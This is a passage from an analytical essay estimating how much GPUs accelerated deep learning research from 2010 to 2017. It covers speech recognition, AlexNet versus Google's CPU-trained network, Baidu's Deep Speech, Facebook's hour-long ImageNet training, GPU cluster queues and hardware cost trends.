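| Group and source | Training speech | Hardware | Time | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, voice search (Dahl and colleagues) | 24 hours | One Tesla C1060 | About 4 days in all | 36.2% → 30.4% of sentences |
| Microsoft, telephone calls (Seide and colleagues) | 309 hours | Tesla C1060 cards | 5.4 days for a network of this size on a newer card | 27.4% → 18.5% of words |
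| Google, voice search (Jaitly and colleagues) | About 5,800 hours | One Tesla C2070 | 13 days per pass | 16.0% → 12.3% of words |
| Google, YouTube (Jaitly and colleagues) | 1,400 hours | One Tesla C2070 | 2.3 days per pass | 52.3% → 47.6% of words |
| IBM, broadcast news (Hinton and colleagues) | 50 hours | Not given | Not given | 18.8% → 17.5% of words |

Dahl and colleagues at Microsoft submitted their paper in September 2010, and Jaitly and colleagues at Google presented theirs in September 2012. Both groups had GPUs, so GPUs can't explain the gap. Microsoft's earlier start is a better explanation, since it had a Toronto student working on the problem by 2010. Google also took on far more data. The size of the improvements doesn't reliably show the effect of the hardware either. The two smallest relative gains, 9% on YouTube and 7% at IBM, came where the older system already adapted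 to each speaker, which left less to improve.

IBM put more effort into parallel training. *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models* (Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau, 2012) describes training spread over many machines, using a method that updates the weights less often but does more computation per update. This was 5.5 times as fast as the standard method for a demanding kind of training that scores whole sentences. Their best network reached a word error rate of 16.4% on a telephone test, compared with the 18.5% Seide and colleagues had reported on the same test a year earlier. Part of the improvement came from the sentence-level training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, but it is evidence that a lab didn't have to train on a single GPU to compete.

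Some of the companies worked on both GPU and CPU training. Google was also training speech networks on clusters of CPUs with a system called DistBelief. At Microsoft, Deng, Hutchinson and Yu worked on a type of network designed for large CPU clusters (*Parallel training for deep stacking networks*, 2012). Most researchers nevertheless stayed with a single GPU, which was simpler. In an IBM paper about training on a supercomputer, *Parallel deep neural network training for LVCSR tasks using blue gene/Q* (2014), Sainath, Chung and colleagues still described this as the most common way to train, and noted that the parallel methods were not always faster on CPU clusters.

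### The telephone study without GPUs

Since the firms make a poor comparison, scaling run times is a better way to estimate what GPUs saved. The 2011 telephone study is a useful case because its best result depended on two training runs that could not overlap: the first network relabelled the training speech, and the second learned from the new labels. In the follow-up, relabelling and retraining lengthened the work from 11.5 to 19.8 days. In the same proportion, the smaller network's 5.4 days become 9.3 days on a GPU. The time on a CPU then depends on the speed-up:

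| Basis for the speed-up | Speed-up | Time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues' estimate | 30 | 279 days |
| The same, with CPU code made 2.9 times as fast | 10.5 | 98 days |
| Intel's tuned matrix multiplication | 3.9 | 36 days |

The answer, somewhere between five weeks and nine months, relies on several assumptions:

- Seide's group would have trained the same network for the same number of passes, on one computer at a time.
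- Speed-ups measured on older GPUs apply to the S2070. It was probably faster than those cards, in which case all three CPU times are too short.
- The speed-up does not change with network size. The Stanford timings from 2009 suggest that CPUs could fall further behind on larger networks.
- In the middle row, the CPU code at Microsoft had as much room for improvement as Google's plain code.
- In the bottom row, matrix multiplication takes up practically all of the training time, and the CPU is as fast as the one Intel tested.

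The nine-month figure is probably too high for a team willing to improve its CPU code. The C1060 had 240 cores, as did the card Intel tested, but Microsoft's speed-up was 30 and Intel's was 3.9. This suggests that Microsoft's CPU program left most of the processor idle. With good code, two runs in a row would have taken one to three months, not far beyond the few weeks that speech researchers were used to. Each earlier design the group had to test would have added to the delay, unless the group could run those tests in parallel on other computers.

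The largest network in the 2012 follow-up took 58.8 days to train on a GPU. On a CPU, it would have taken more than seven months at Intel's ratio of GPU to CPU speed, or nearly five years at Dahl's. Without GPUs, Microsoft would probably have trained a smaller network and accepted a higher error rate.

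## Image recognition, 2011–2013: 16,000 processor cores against a few GPUs

A firm with enough ordinary servers could train a large network without GPUs. By the end of 2011, Google had used 1,000 servers to train an image network with a billion weights, more than six times as many as Microsoft's largest speech network had. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest with networks that each trained on two gaming GPUs. In 2013 a group at Stanford trained a network as large as Google's on three machines with GPUs.

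*TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) compares the first two networks, one trained on 16,000 CPU cores for three days and the other on two GPUs for six days. That is 4,000 core-days for every GPU-day. The networks had different designs and learned different tasks, so this ratio doesn't measure a speed-up.

| | Google | Toronto (AlexNet) | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 60 million | 1 billion |
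| Training images | 10 million, unlabelled | 1.2 million, labelled | 10 million, unlabelled |
| Hardware | 1,000 machines, 16,000 CPU cores | Two GTX 580 cards | Three machines, 12 GTX 680 cards |
| Training time | Three days | Five to six days | "A couple of days" |
| Approximate price | $1 million | $1,000 for the cards | $20,000 |

### Google's thousand machines

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network to reconstruct each image from a few active features. They then checked every unit in the network and found that the best one distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for classifying every image as not a face. Other units responded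 to cats and human bodies.

The network was so large because, unlike a convolutional network, it did not share weights between units. A billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes, and training needs more memory for intermediate results. Graphics cards typically had less than 6 gigabytes, and *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) explains that Google used CPUs partly because a GPU helped little when the model did not fit in its memory. Google also had spare capacity in its data centres. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the company had discussed GPUs since 2006 but concluded that the few programs able to use special hardware could run "virtually for free" on that capacity.

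Google's software, DistBelief, divided the work in two ways. It split each copy of the network across 169 machines, which is called model parallelism. Each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, so different machines could handle different regions without exchanging much data. DistBelief also ran five copies at once, each on its own fifth of the images, which is called data parallelism.

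Separate programs called parameter servers held the current weights in 256 parts. Each copy of the model fetched the weights, computed corrections from a batch of 100 images and sent them back without waiting for the other copies. The copies therefore often used slightly outdated weights, but a slow machine delayed only one copy.

Adding machines gave diminishing returns. Dean and colleagues found that a network with 1.7 billion weights ran about 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. A speech network with 42 million weights ran 2.2 times as fast on eight machines, and adding more slowed it down. Running many copies of the speech network worked better. With enough copies, the cluster reached a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time one GPU needed, but the researchers aimed to minimise training time "regardless of resource requirements".

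### AlexNet's two gaming cards

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its annual contest used 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first appeared in 2012) described the network later known as AlexNet, which had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

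The network was too big for one GTX 580, which had 3 gigabytes of memory and cost about $500. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the units of each layer on each of two cards. To limit copying, the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. In the fourth convolutional layer, for example, units received input only from the third-layer units on the same card. The CPU cropped and flipped the next batch of photographs while the GPUs trained on the current one. Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs.

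The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but it took much more than one six-day run. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five networks reduced it to 16.4%. To reach 15.3%, Krizhevsky and colleagues added two networks that they had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, which had more than ten times as many photographs as the contest set. Training the first five networks alone would have taken one pair of cards about four weeks. The single network with an error of 18.2% would still have won the contest by eight percentage points.

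### Google's experiment on GPUs

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues used GPUs to repeat Google's experiment. Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both papers, and Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA co-wrote the Stanford one.

Their cluster had 16 servers with four GTX 680 cards each. Running separate copies of the neural network, as Google did, would have been slow over an ordinary office network, because sending 250 million weights would have taken at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed milliseconds to process an image. The group bought a much faster network, InfiniBand, and used model parallelism alone. All the GPUs worked on the same 96 images at once, each handling one region of each image and fetching what it needed from its neighbours.

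The first GPU code ran at less than a third of the card's peak speed. Each unit was connected to only a small patch, so the weight matrix was mostly zeros, which GPUs process inefficiently. Coates and colleagues changed the network so that blocks of units looked at the same patch, which turned the work into many ordinary matrix multiplications. The main calculations then ran more than twice as fast.

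Their system could train a billion-weight network on three machines in a couple of days. In a network with 1.8 billion weights, the best face unit scored 88.2%, compared with 81.7% in Google's network, and the best cat unit scored 73.0%, compared with 74.8%. The two networks were not tested on quite the same images, so small differences between their scores mean little.

The group then used all 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion weights in about three days. Its best units were worse than the smaller network's at detecting faces, bodies and cats. GPUs had made a much larger experiment affordable, but Coates and colleagues acknowledged that they had not found a design that made good use of the extra size.

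### Where the difference came from

The Stanford experiment is the closest match to Google's. It used twelve GPUs for about two days, or about 24 GPU-days, while Google used 48,000 core-days, a ratio of 2,000 core-days to one GPU-day. Chip speed can explain only a small part of this difference. Intel's ratio of 3.9 four-core CPUs to one GTX 280 makes that card equal to about 16 cores. If a GTX 680 was three times as fast, Stanford's twelve cards would have matched about 560 well-used cores, not 16,000.

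Much of the remaining gap probably came from coordinating the machines. A twelvefold gain from 81 machines means that each did about 15% as much useful work as it would have alone. At that rate, Google's 16,000 cores did the work of about 2,400. Some of the cores also spent their time reading data or sending messages instead of calculating. Google also trained all the layers together, while Stanford trained them one after another. A smaller CPU cluster with a faster network might have narrowed the gap considerably.

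The prices are rough estimates. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put Google's equipment at about $1 million and Stanford's at about $20,000. The lower figure must be for the three-machine version, since 64 graphics cards at about $500 each would have cost about $32,000. According to Parrish in *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed a larger saving, a hundredfold in both cost and energy.

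The experiment cost Google less than the purchase price of the servers. If $1 million of servers lasts three years, using them for three days costs about $2,700 before electricity and staff. Google could also afford to repeat such runs, and Le and colleagues also ran the rival methods they tested on 1,000 machines for three days. The saving from using GPUs mattered more to people without a data centre. Few university groups could borrow 1,000 machines even once, but a student with two $500 cards could train a network like AlexNet about 60 times a year.

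Other groups did take up very large networks. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), Ni, Pearce and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained a network with 15 billion weights in eight days on 98 GPU nodes. But the laboratory had a supercomputing centre and ample hardware, so this is weak evidence that GPUs opened the field to poorer groups, and AlexNet is better evidence.

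### AlexNet's design

AlexNet is harder to compare with Google's network, but both groups tested on a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories and 9 million images. With one guess per image, Google's network was right 19.2% of the time, and a version of AlexNet with one extra layer was right 32.6% of the time. The groups split the images into training and test sets differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

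Google had far more hardware and got the worse result, so the difference must lie mainly in the design and training of the networks. AlexNet's design did not strictly require a GPU, as Google showed after the contest. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, wrote that the company had built and trained similar models with large-scale software from Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng's group. This software was presumably DistBelief, which ran on CPUs. On Google's test photographs, the models had twice the average precision of the other approaches the company had tried.

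Google could therefore probably have trained AlexNet in 2011 if its researchers had thought of it. GPUs let three people in Toronto run the experiment without asking a large company for its servers. The hardware may also have helped them find the design, since they could remove a layer or change a setting and see the effect within a week. Trying a new idea at Google could be awkward even with plenty of processors. According to Abadi and colleagues, testing a new training algorithm in DistBelief meant modifying the parameter servers' C++ code, which put off most of its users.

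### Google buys the company, then the GPUs

The Toronto researchers formed a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it at a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe in December 2012 (Metz, 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). According to 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, the bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a small London startup, and Google bought the company in March 2013. Google paid $44 million, 44 times the reported price of the thousand machines. Rival bids pushed up the price, but it still suggests that Google was shorter of people with this expertise than of processors.

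Hinton worked at Google for the next decade and Sutskever for a few years. Google launched photo search based on the new models a little over six months after the contest. It had trained them on 5,000 images per category, compared with about 1,000 in the contest.

Google's large purchase of GPUs seems to have had a different cause. Jouppi and colleagues traced it to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres, so spare capacity would no longer be enough. Google began designing its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to run trained networks, and bought off-the-shelf GPUs to train them. It had changed its mind about special hardware because it expected to serve millions of users, and its researchers got GPUs as part of the same plan. Jouppi and colleagues gave no figure for the research time this saved.

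By early 2016 Google had training systems with thousands of GPUs on hundreds of machines, according to *TensorFlow* (2016), a white paper on the company's new software. Google was also well into developing a TPU for training by that May, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) recounts. It kept using GPUs, and SiliconANGLE (2026) put Google's stock of NVIDIA GPUs at well over a million.

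### GPU memory, training time and ImageNet

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and "the amount of training time that we are willing to tolerate" were the main limits on the size of their network. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". One of their tests suggests that the memory limit had done little harm so far. On the 2010 contest data, a network small enough for one GPU, with about half as many filters in most convolutional layers, had a top-5 error only 1.2 percentage points higher than the two-GPU version. If the gap had been similar in the 2012 contest, a single one-GPU network would have had an error of about 19.4% and still beaten the runner-up by a wide margin.

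Sutskever told Communications of the ACM in 2016 that the ideas behind neural networks were old and that the general-purpose GPU "was a key enabler of their success". This is hard to dispute for the Toronto group, which had no thousand-machine cluster. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says the GPUs were hundreds of times as fast as a CPU. That is well above the 4- to 73-fold speed-ups that researchers had measured for whole training runs or matrix multiplication on earlier cards.

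The training data were just as necessary. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project at Princeton and then Stanford, had earlier built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories. AlexNet could have memorised a collection that small. ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. The labels mattered too. When Le and colleagues tested their network on all 22,000 categories, it classified 13.6% of images correctly after training on labelled images alone. Starting the training from features learned on unlabelled images raised this only to 15.8%.

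ImageNet did not produce the breakthrough by itself either. Entries using support vector machines, an older method, won the contest in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. Li later described 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. If the result needed all three, it makes no sense to give GPUs a percentage of the credit.

Collecting the data could also have taken much longer. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did it in two. By that estimate, the marketplace saved more than 16 years, but without it Li would probably have built a smaller collection.

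## Baidu, Google and Facebook, 2014–2017: shorter experiments as a research strategy

By the mid-2010s, the large AI labs had plenty of GPUs, and some labs made shortening their experiments a goal in itself. They expected this to make research better as well as quicker, because a researcher who gets a result the same afternoon can use it to choose the next test.

### Dean's scale

Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research group, put the argument in the form of a scale. Dean, in *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, a set of slides from 2017, sorted experiments by their turnaround time:

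| Turnaround time | Dean's description |
|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Interactive research and instant gratification |
| One to four days | Tolerable; researchers run many experiments in parallel instead of working interactively |
| One to four weeks | High-value experiments only; progress stalls |
| More than a month | "Don't even try" |

Research has "a very different qualitative feel" when an experiment takes minutes or hours instead of a month, Dean said in a talk transcribed in Ochtarcus' *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*.

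Dean's scale is a rule of thumb, and not everyone followed it, as Microsoft's speech group had shown with its 59-day run. But it distinguishes between time savings that the project-time formula treats alike. Cutting a run from three days to two saves 24 hours, and so does cutting one from 25 hours to one hour, but on Dean's scale only the second cut changes how people work.

According to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, Google aimed to train in a day what would take a single GPU six weeks, which requires a 42-fold speed-up. Dean reported a 58-fold speed-up on 64 GPUs for an image network. A model that scaled equally well would have needed about 46 GPUs to meet the goal.

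### Baidu's Deep Speech

Several people from Stanford's billion-weight experiment, including Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, now worked at the Silicon Valley research lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described a network trained to turn recordings directly into letters, whereas the earlier speech systems had used a network for only one part of the task.

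Hannun and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processed each recording step by step and carried information from one step to the next. Because steps that must happen in order are hard to divide among processors, they made only one of the network's five layers recurrent. They also cut each recording in half, so that one GPU could work forwards from the beginning while another worked backwards from the end. The two GPUs exchanged results in the middle and swapped roles.

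A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reported a sevenfold speed-up over this system and stated that "experiments that previously took weeks now run in days". Training one of the new networks would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, but took three to five days on 8 or 16 GPUs. That is also a seven- or eightfold drop, but it reflects the use of more GPUs rather than the improvement over the earlier system.

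Each GPU trained on different recordings, and after every batch the GPUs added up their gradients, a step called all-reduce, so that every copy of the model had the same weights. Unlike Google with DistBelief, Baidu's researchers kept the copies synchronized because this made runs repeatable, and when a run could not be repeated, the cause was often a serious bug.

Most of the engineering went into removing delays around the main calculation:

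- Baidu wrote its own all-reduce program, which avoided unnecessary copying through the CPU's memory. On eight GPUs, it cut the time spent on this step from 13.6 hours per pass through the data to 41 minutes. Whole training runs became 2.5 times as fast as with the standard software.
- The comparison of the network's output with the correct transcript had run on the CPU. Moving it to the GPU cut training time by 10% to 20%.
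- The standard programs for reserving memory were slow with very long recordings, and one of them sometimes more than doubled the running time. Baidu replaced them.

These gains all came from software, and if they multiply, the combined gain is about sixfold at most. Without the new all-reduce program, runs of three to five days would have taken roughly 8 to 12 days on the same GPUs, which would put them in Dean's category of "high-value experiments only".

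### Did the extra experiments produce the better model?

On an internal test of 3,300 recordings, Baidu's word error rate fell from 24.0% to 13.6% between the two systems. The new network had a different design, more weights and more training data. Amodei and colleagues also varied these things separately, on another set of recordings, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributed:

| Change | Word error rate | Relative reduction |
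|---|---|---|
| Design: from one recurrent layer to seven, plus other changes, with 35 to 38 million weights | 13.6% → 8.6% | 36% |
| Size: from 38 million to 100 million weights | 9.1% → 7.8% | 14% |
| Data: from 6,000 to 12,000 hours of speech | 9.5% → 8.5% | 11% |

The design mattered most, and the group found it by experiment. Its published results cover more than 30 trained networks.

Splitting each run over several GPUs shortened Baidu's experiments but didn't necessarily let it try more designs. Suppose a lab has eight GPUs and wants to train 32 networks. Training them one at a time on all eight GPUs, at four days each, takes about 18 weeks. Training eight at a time on one GPU each, at four and a half weeks per network, also takes about 18 weeks. But with the first method, the lab can use earlier results to choose what to train next 31 times, compared with only three times with the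 second. Shorter runs therefore help when the choice of one experiment depends on the result of another.

At Baidu, experiments often depended on the results of earlier ones. The group tried two ways of applying batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range, before finding a third that worked. It then used batch normalisation and seven recurrent layers in all its tests of convolutional layers, because both had done well in earlier tests.

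Small networks took less computing to test, but the results could have misled the group. Batch normalisation raised the error of a network with one recurrent layer from 13.6% to 14.4%, but lowered that of a network with seven from 10.8% to 9.5%. A lab with only enough computing power to test shallow networks would probably have dropped the technique. Similarly, a more elaborate type of recurrent layer did better than the simple type in networks with 38 million weights but had no advantage in networks with 100 million, although the larger networks differed in other ways too.

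There is good evidence that the experiments produced the better model, but weaker evidence that they had to be fast, because no comparable group tried the same thing on slower machines. Four experiments in a row would have taken three to six months on single GPUs, compared with two or three weeks on Baidu's system. A patient lab could have waited that long, but it might also have given up on batch normalisation after two months and two failed experiments.

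### ImageNet in an hour at Facebook

*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) describes how Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook shortened a training run that was already tolerable on Dean's scale. Training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet took 29 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, and the group wanted to use 256.

A GPU works efficiently only if it has enough images to process at once, in this case 32. Going from 8 GPUs to 256 therefore increased the batch from 256 images to 8,192. Training still used each image 90 times, but it updated the network's weights only about 14,000 times instead of 450,000, so each update had to improve the network more.

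The size of a change depends on the learning rate, the number by which the training program multiplies each correction before applying it. Goyal and colleagues used a simple rule: when the batch becomes k times as large, make the learning rate k times as large. To see why this could work, let w be the weights, η the learning rate, and g₁ to gₖ the corrections computed from k small batches. After k small steps, the weights are

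w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ).

A single step on one large batch uses the average of the corrections, with a new learning rate η′:

w − η′(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)/k.

The two results are equal if η′ = kη and the corrections are the same in both cases. In the first case, the weights shift slightly before each new correction, so the assumption of equal corrections is reasonable when the weights change slowly. It fails at the start of training, when they change fast, so the group added a warm-up that raised the learning rate in equal increments from its old value of 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five passes through the data.

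| Batch size | Learning rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1, unchanged | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 for five passes, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | Gradual rise from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

With the gradual warm-up, the large batch performed almost as well as the small one. Using 32 times as many GPUs made training 29 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of about 90%. The GPUs lost little time to communication because they began sharing the gradients for one layer while still calculating those for the next.

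The method worked only up to a certain batch size. The error rose to about 24.8% at 16,384 images per batch, and training failed altogether above 65,536. Using a dataset five times as large did not noticeably raise this limit. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017), from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, later reported training the same kind of network in 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, batches of about 32,000 images and a modified warm-up. The error was 25.1%, more than a percentage point above Facebook's.

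Facebook's total GPU time rose from 232 GPU-hours to about 256. In 29 hours, a lab with 256 GPUs could run 32 experiments side by side with the old method or 29 in a row with the new one. As at Baidu, the benefit was that researchers could use each result before starting the next experiment.

Ample computing also let Goyal and colleagues train each main version of the network five times and report how much the error varied by chance, typically by about 0.1 percentage points. They noted that earlier ImageNet work had generally not done this, largely for lack of resources, and warned that conclusions from a single run could be unreliable. Without the repeated runs, they could not have judged whether the 0.14-point difference between the large and small batches was due to chance.

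### NVIDIA's figures and the labs' measurements

In a post by Jensen Huang about the same period, NVIDIA claimed that GPUs sped up neural networks by 10 to 20 times and cut each round of training "from weeks to days". It also claimed to have made training 50 times as fast in three years through better chips, systems, software and algorithms.

Google was a seller too, since it rented out its TPUs. Dean, in *Systems and Machine Learning*, slides from 2018, quoted a Lyft executive who said that work that normally took days could now take hours. But the slides also gave figures for two of Google's own models, with the old running times:

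| Source | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, neural networks in general | "Weeks" | "Days" | 10–20× |
| Amodei and colleagues, speech | 3–6 weeks on one GPU | 3–5 days on 8 or 16 GPUs | About 7–8× |
| Goyal and colleagues, images | 29 hours on 8 GPUs | 1 hour on 256 GPUs | 29× |
| Dean, search ranking | 132 hours on 275 CPU machines | 9 hours on 16 TPU devices | 14.2× |
| Dean, images | 216 hours on the previous system | 22 hours on 16 TPU devices | 9.8× |

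NVIDIA's range is plausible given these results, but it is hard to use without a baseline. Huang also wrote in his post that 12 GPUs had matched 2,000 CPUs in Google's cat-recognition project. That is about 167 CPUs per GPU, around ten times the general claim. However, Google had trouble coordinating a thousand machines, a problem that a buyer replacing a single CPU would not have had.

A phrase like "weeks to days" also leaves out the number of chips and the contribution of the labs' own software. Facebook's researchers got their result 28 hours sooner by using 32 times as many GPUs, which is worthwhile only if those GPUs would otherwise be idle or the result is urgent. Baidu would have waited 2.5 times as long on the same GPUs if it had used the standard all-reduce software instead of its own. Software improvements also sped up existing hardware. According to Dean, the time to train ResNet-50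 on a single TPU device fell from 1,402 minutes in December 2017 to 785 minutes a few months later.

### Waiting for a GPU

These figures all exclude the wait for a free machine, although Dean's scale is based on turnaround time, which includes it. With the shared cluster's median wait of two days for multi-GPU jobs, Facebook's old run would have taken 77 hours from submission to result, and the new one 49. Training would have been 29 times as fast, but turnaround only 1.6 times as fast. The real difference could be smaller still, because a job that needs 256 GPUs at once usually waits longer than one that needs eight.

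The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described such waiting in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026). Ai2 has thousands of modern NVIDIA GPUs for about 150 researchers, who at any moment have outstanding requests for two to three times more GPUs than are available.

The institute's old scheduler ranked jobs by priority, but users learned to work around it, and eventually every job that ran had high priority. Some researchers started jobs that did nothing, to hold GPUs for later, because they otherwise could not get one quickly enough to track down a bug while they were working on it. A debugging test may run for only a few minutes, so even an hour in the queue makes debugging too slow to be interactive. The idle jobs made everyone else wait longer, while the cluster looked fully occupied.

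Ai2 then tried giving important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a team had nothing ready to run. Under the current system, managers set each project's share of GPU time in advance, and the scheduler uses those shares to choose among waiting jobs. This should shorten the wait for the projects that managers value most and reduce some of the idle time. Other projects will still wait, because the scheduler can't give the same GPU-hour to two or three jobs.

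The problem existed in the 2010s as well. Damion Yates, a reliability engineer, joined DeepMind about ten years before he appeared on the Google podcast The Prodcast in 2026. He recalled that researchers at DeepMind, by then part of Google, would try to launch an experiment and find no GPUs or TPUs left. They then told the hundred or so other people in the company that the location was full and that everyone should start using another. Google's dashboards showed a job's memory use and CPU time but not its GPU time, so Yates had to build a system to measure it.

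### Larger models instead of shorter runs

Gustafson's point about faster computers also applies to clusters, where researchers tend to submit more or larger jobs instead of letting the queue shrink. Yates said that when DeepMind gained access to another data centre, the researchers doubled their capacity and ran more experiments rather than keeping part of the new centre as a backup.

Baidu used its speed-up in the same way. The new speech networks needed nearly eight times as much calculation per recording as the first Deep Speech, and the English training data had grown from over 7,000 hours to almost 12,000, so a full training run took about 13 times as much work. Even with a sevenfold speed-up, the new network would have taken almost twice as long to train as the old one, given the same number of passes through the data. The reduction from weeks to days is relative to running the new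 networks on the old system, not to the lab's earlier experiments.

Image recognition followed a similar pattern. Training AlexNet in 2012 took five to six days on two GPUs, or 10 to 12 GPU-days. Five years later, training ResNet-50 took 29 hours on eight much faster GPUs, or just under 10 GPU-days. The GPU time needed to train a standard ImageNet network had hardly changed despite the faster chips, because researchers had moved to networks that needed far more calculation. Training finished sooner mainly because a lab now used eight GPUs instead of two.

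Demand for computing grew even faster for the most ambitious projects. In 2019 Dean cited an OpenAI analysis in which the computing used for a selection of prominent AI results doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, rising demand would offset a speed-up like Baidu's in less than ten months. Computing for ordinary experiments grew more slowly, but the trend explains why Google designed its training chips to work in large groups.

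Dean also proposed using computing power to search for network designs. Google was testing a method in which a program generated ten networks, trained them for a few hours and used the results to generate better ones. Dean estimated that such techniques could require 5 to 1,000 times as much computing for training, and reported that networks found this way outperformed those designed by people. Each experiment was short enough to count as interactive, but a program now chose the next one. This reduced the human work in a project, which faster chips had not done.

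## How many years earlier GPUs brought the 2012 image-recognition result

Without GPUs, other hardware would eventually have become cheap enough to train AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. A small lab like the one in Toronto would probably have had to wait three to seven years, while a company willing to spend more might not have had to wait for hardware. This estimate comes from shifting a hardware trend and depends on several assumptions that nobody can test directly.

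Suppose that a dollar spent on GPUs in 2012 bought S times as much computation as a dollar spent on CPUs. Suppose also that, without GPUs, the amount of training a dollar can buy doubles g times a year. After T years it has grown by a factor of 2^(gT). A lab with an unchanged budget can train the same network once this factor reaches S:

2^(gT) = S, so T = log₂(S)/g.

Here log₂(S), the number of doublings needed to make up for the missing GPUs, is 3.3 for S = 10 and 5.6 for S = 50. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, then g = 0.5 and the delay is 6.6 or 11.3 years, which moves the result to 2019 or early 2024.

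The estimated delay varies much less than the disputed GPU speed-ups. At g = 0.5, Intel's figure of 3.9 for matrix multiplication gives a delay of 3.9 years, and Stanford's 73 gives 12.4 years, so a nineteenfold difference in speed-up produces a threefold difference in delay. These estimates treat the speed-up as equal to S, which is correct only if the two machines cost the same, and that is roughly true at best. An error in g has a larger effect, since halving g doubles the delay.

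### How fast hardware was getting cheaper

Estimates of g, the growth rate of computing power per dollar, differ by period and by what they count. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) combined several earlier datasets and found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, but more slowly towards the end. For GPUs alone, Epoch AI examined 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years.

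| Trend | Years per tenfold gain | g | Delay if S = 10 | Delay if S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, about 1990–2015 (AI Impacts) | 4 | 0.83 | 4 years | 6.8 years |
| Floating-point operations per dollar since the 1940s (AI Impacts) | 7.7 | 0.43 | 7.7 years | 13.1 years |
| GPUs, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 8.2 | 0.41 | 8.2 years | 13.9 years |
| Cheapest hardware, about 2011–2017 (AI Impacts) | 10–16 | 0.21–0.33 | 10–16 years | 17–27 years |

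The last row gives the longest delays and covers the most relevant years, since the wait would have begun in 2012. The GPU row describes the chips that this scenario removes, so it is useful only as a guide to how fast some other parallel chip might have improved.

CPU performance has also consistently lagged behind Moore's law (a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years) since 2000, rising about a hundredfold, according to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023). After 2005 the time to finish a single task fell more slowly than before, but the number of tasks a chip could finish in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015 because chips gained more cores. Neural network training can use many cores, so the number of tasks finished is the better measure for it. Even so, g = 0.5 looks slightly generous for CPUs after 2012.

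### A million times the computers of 1990

A remark by Jeff Dean allows a rough check without a value for S. As a student in 1990, Dean wrote a thesis on training neural networks in parallel and hoped that 64 processors would make the networks useful. Dean (2022) wrote in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that networks actually needed "about one million times more computational power" than the computers of the time had. Dean added that computers this powerful began to appear in about 2008, thanks to Moore's law.

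A million-fold increase is almost exactly 20 doublings. Moore's law gives only nine doublings in 18 years, or about 500-fold. Even the fastest trend in the table gives a factor of about 32,000 by 2008. The remaining factor of about 30 must have come from other sources, such as GPUs, larger clusters or larger budgets. It is within the range of GPU speed-ups that researchers had measured.

If ordinary computers had improved tenfold every four years, they would have reached the million-fold mark in 2014, two years after AlexNet, but at tenfold every 7.7 years it would have taken them until 2036. Dean's figure is a round number from memory and doesn't refer specifically to AlexNet, so it doesn't show which date is more accurate.

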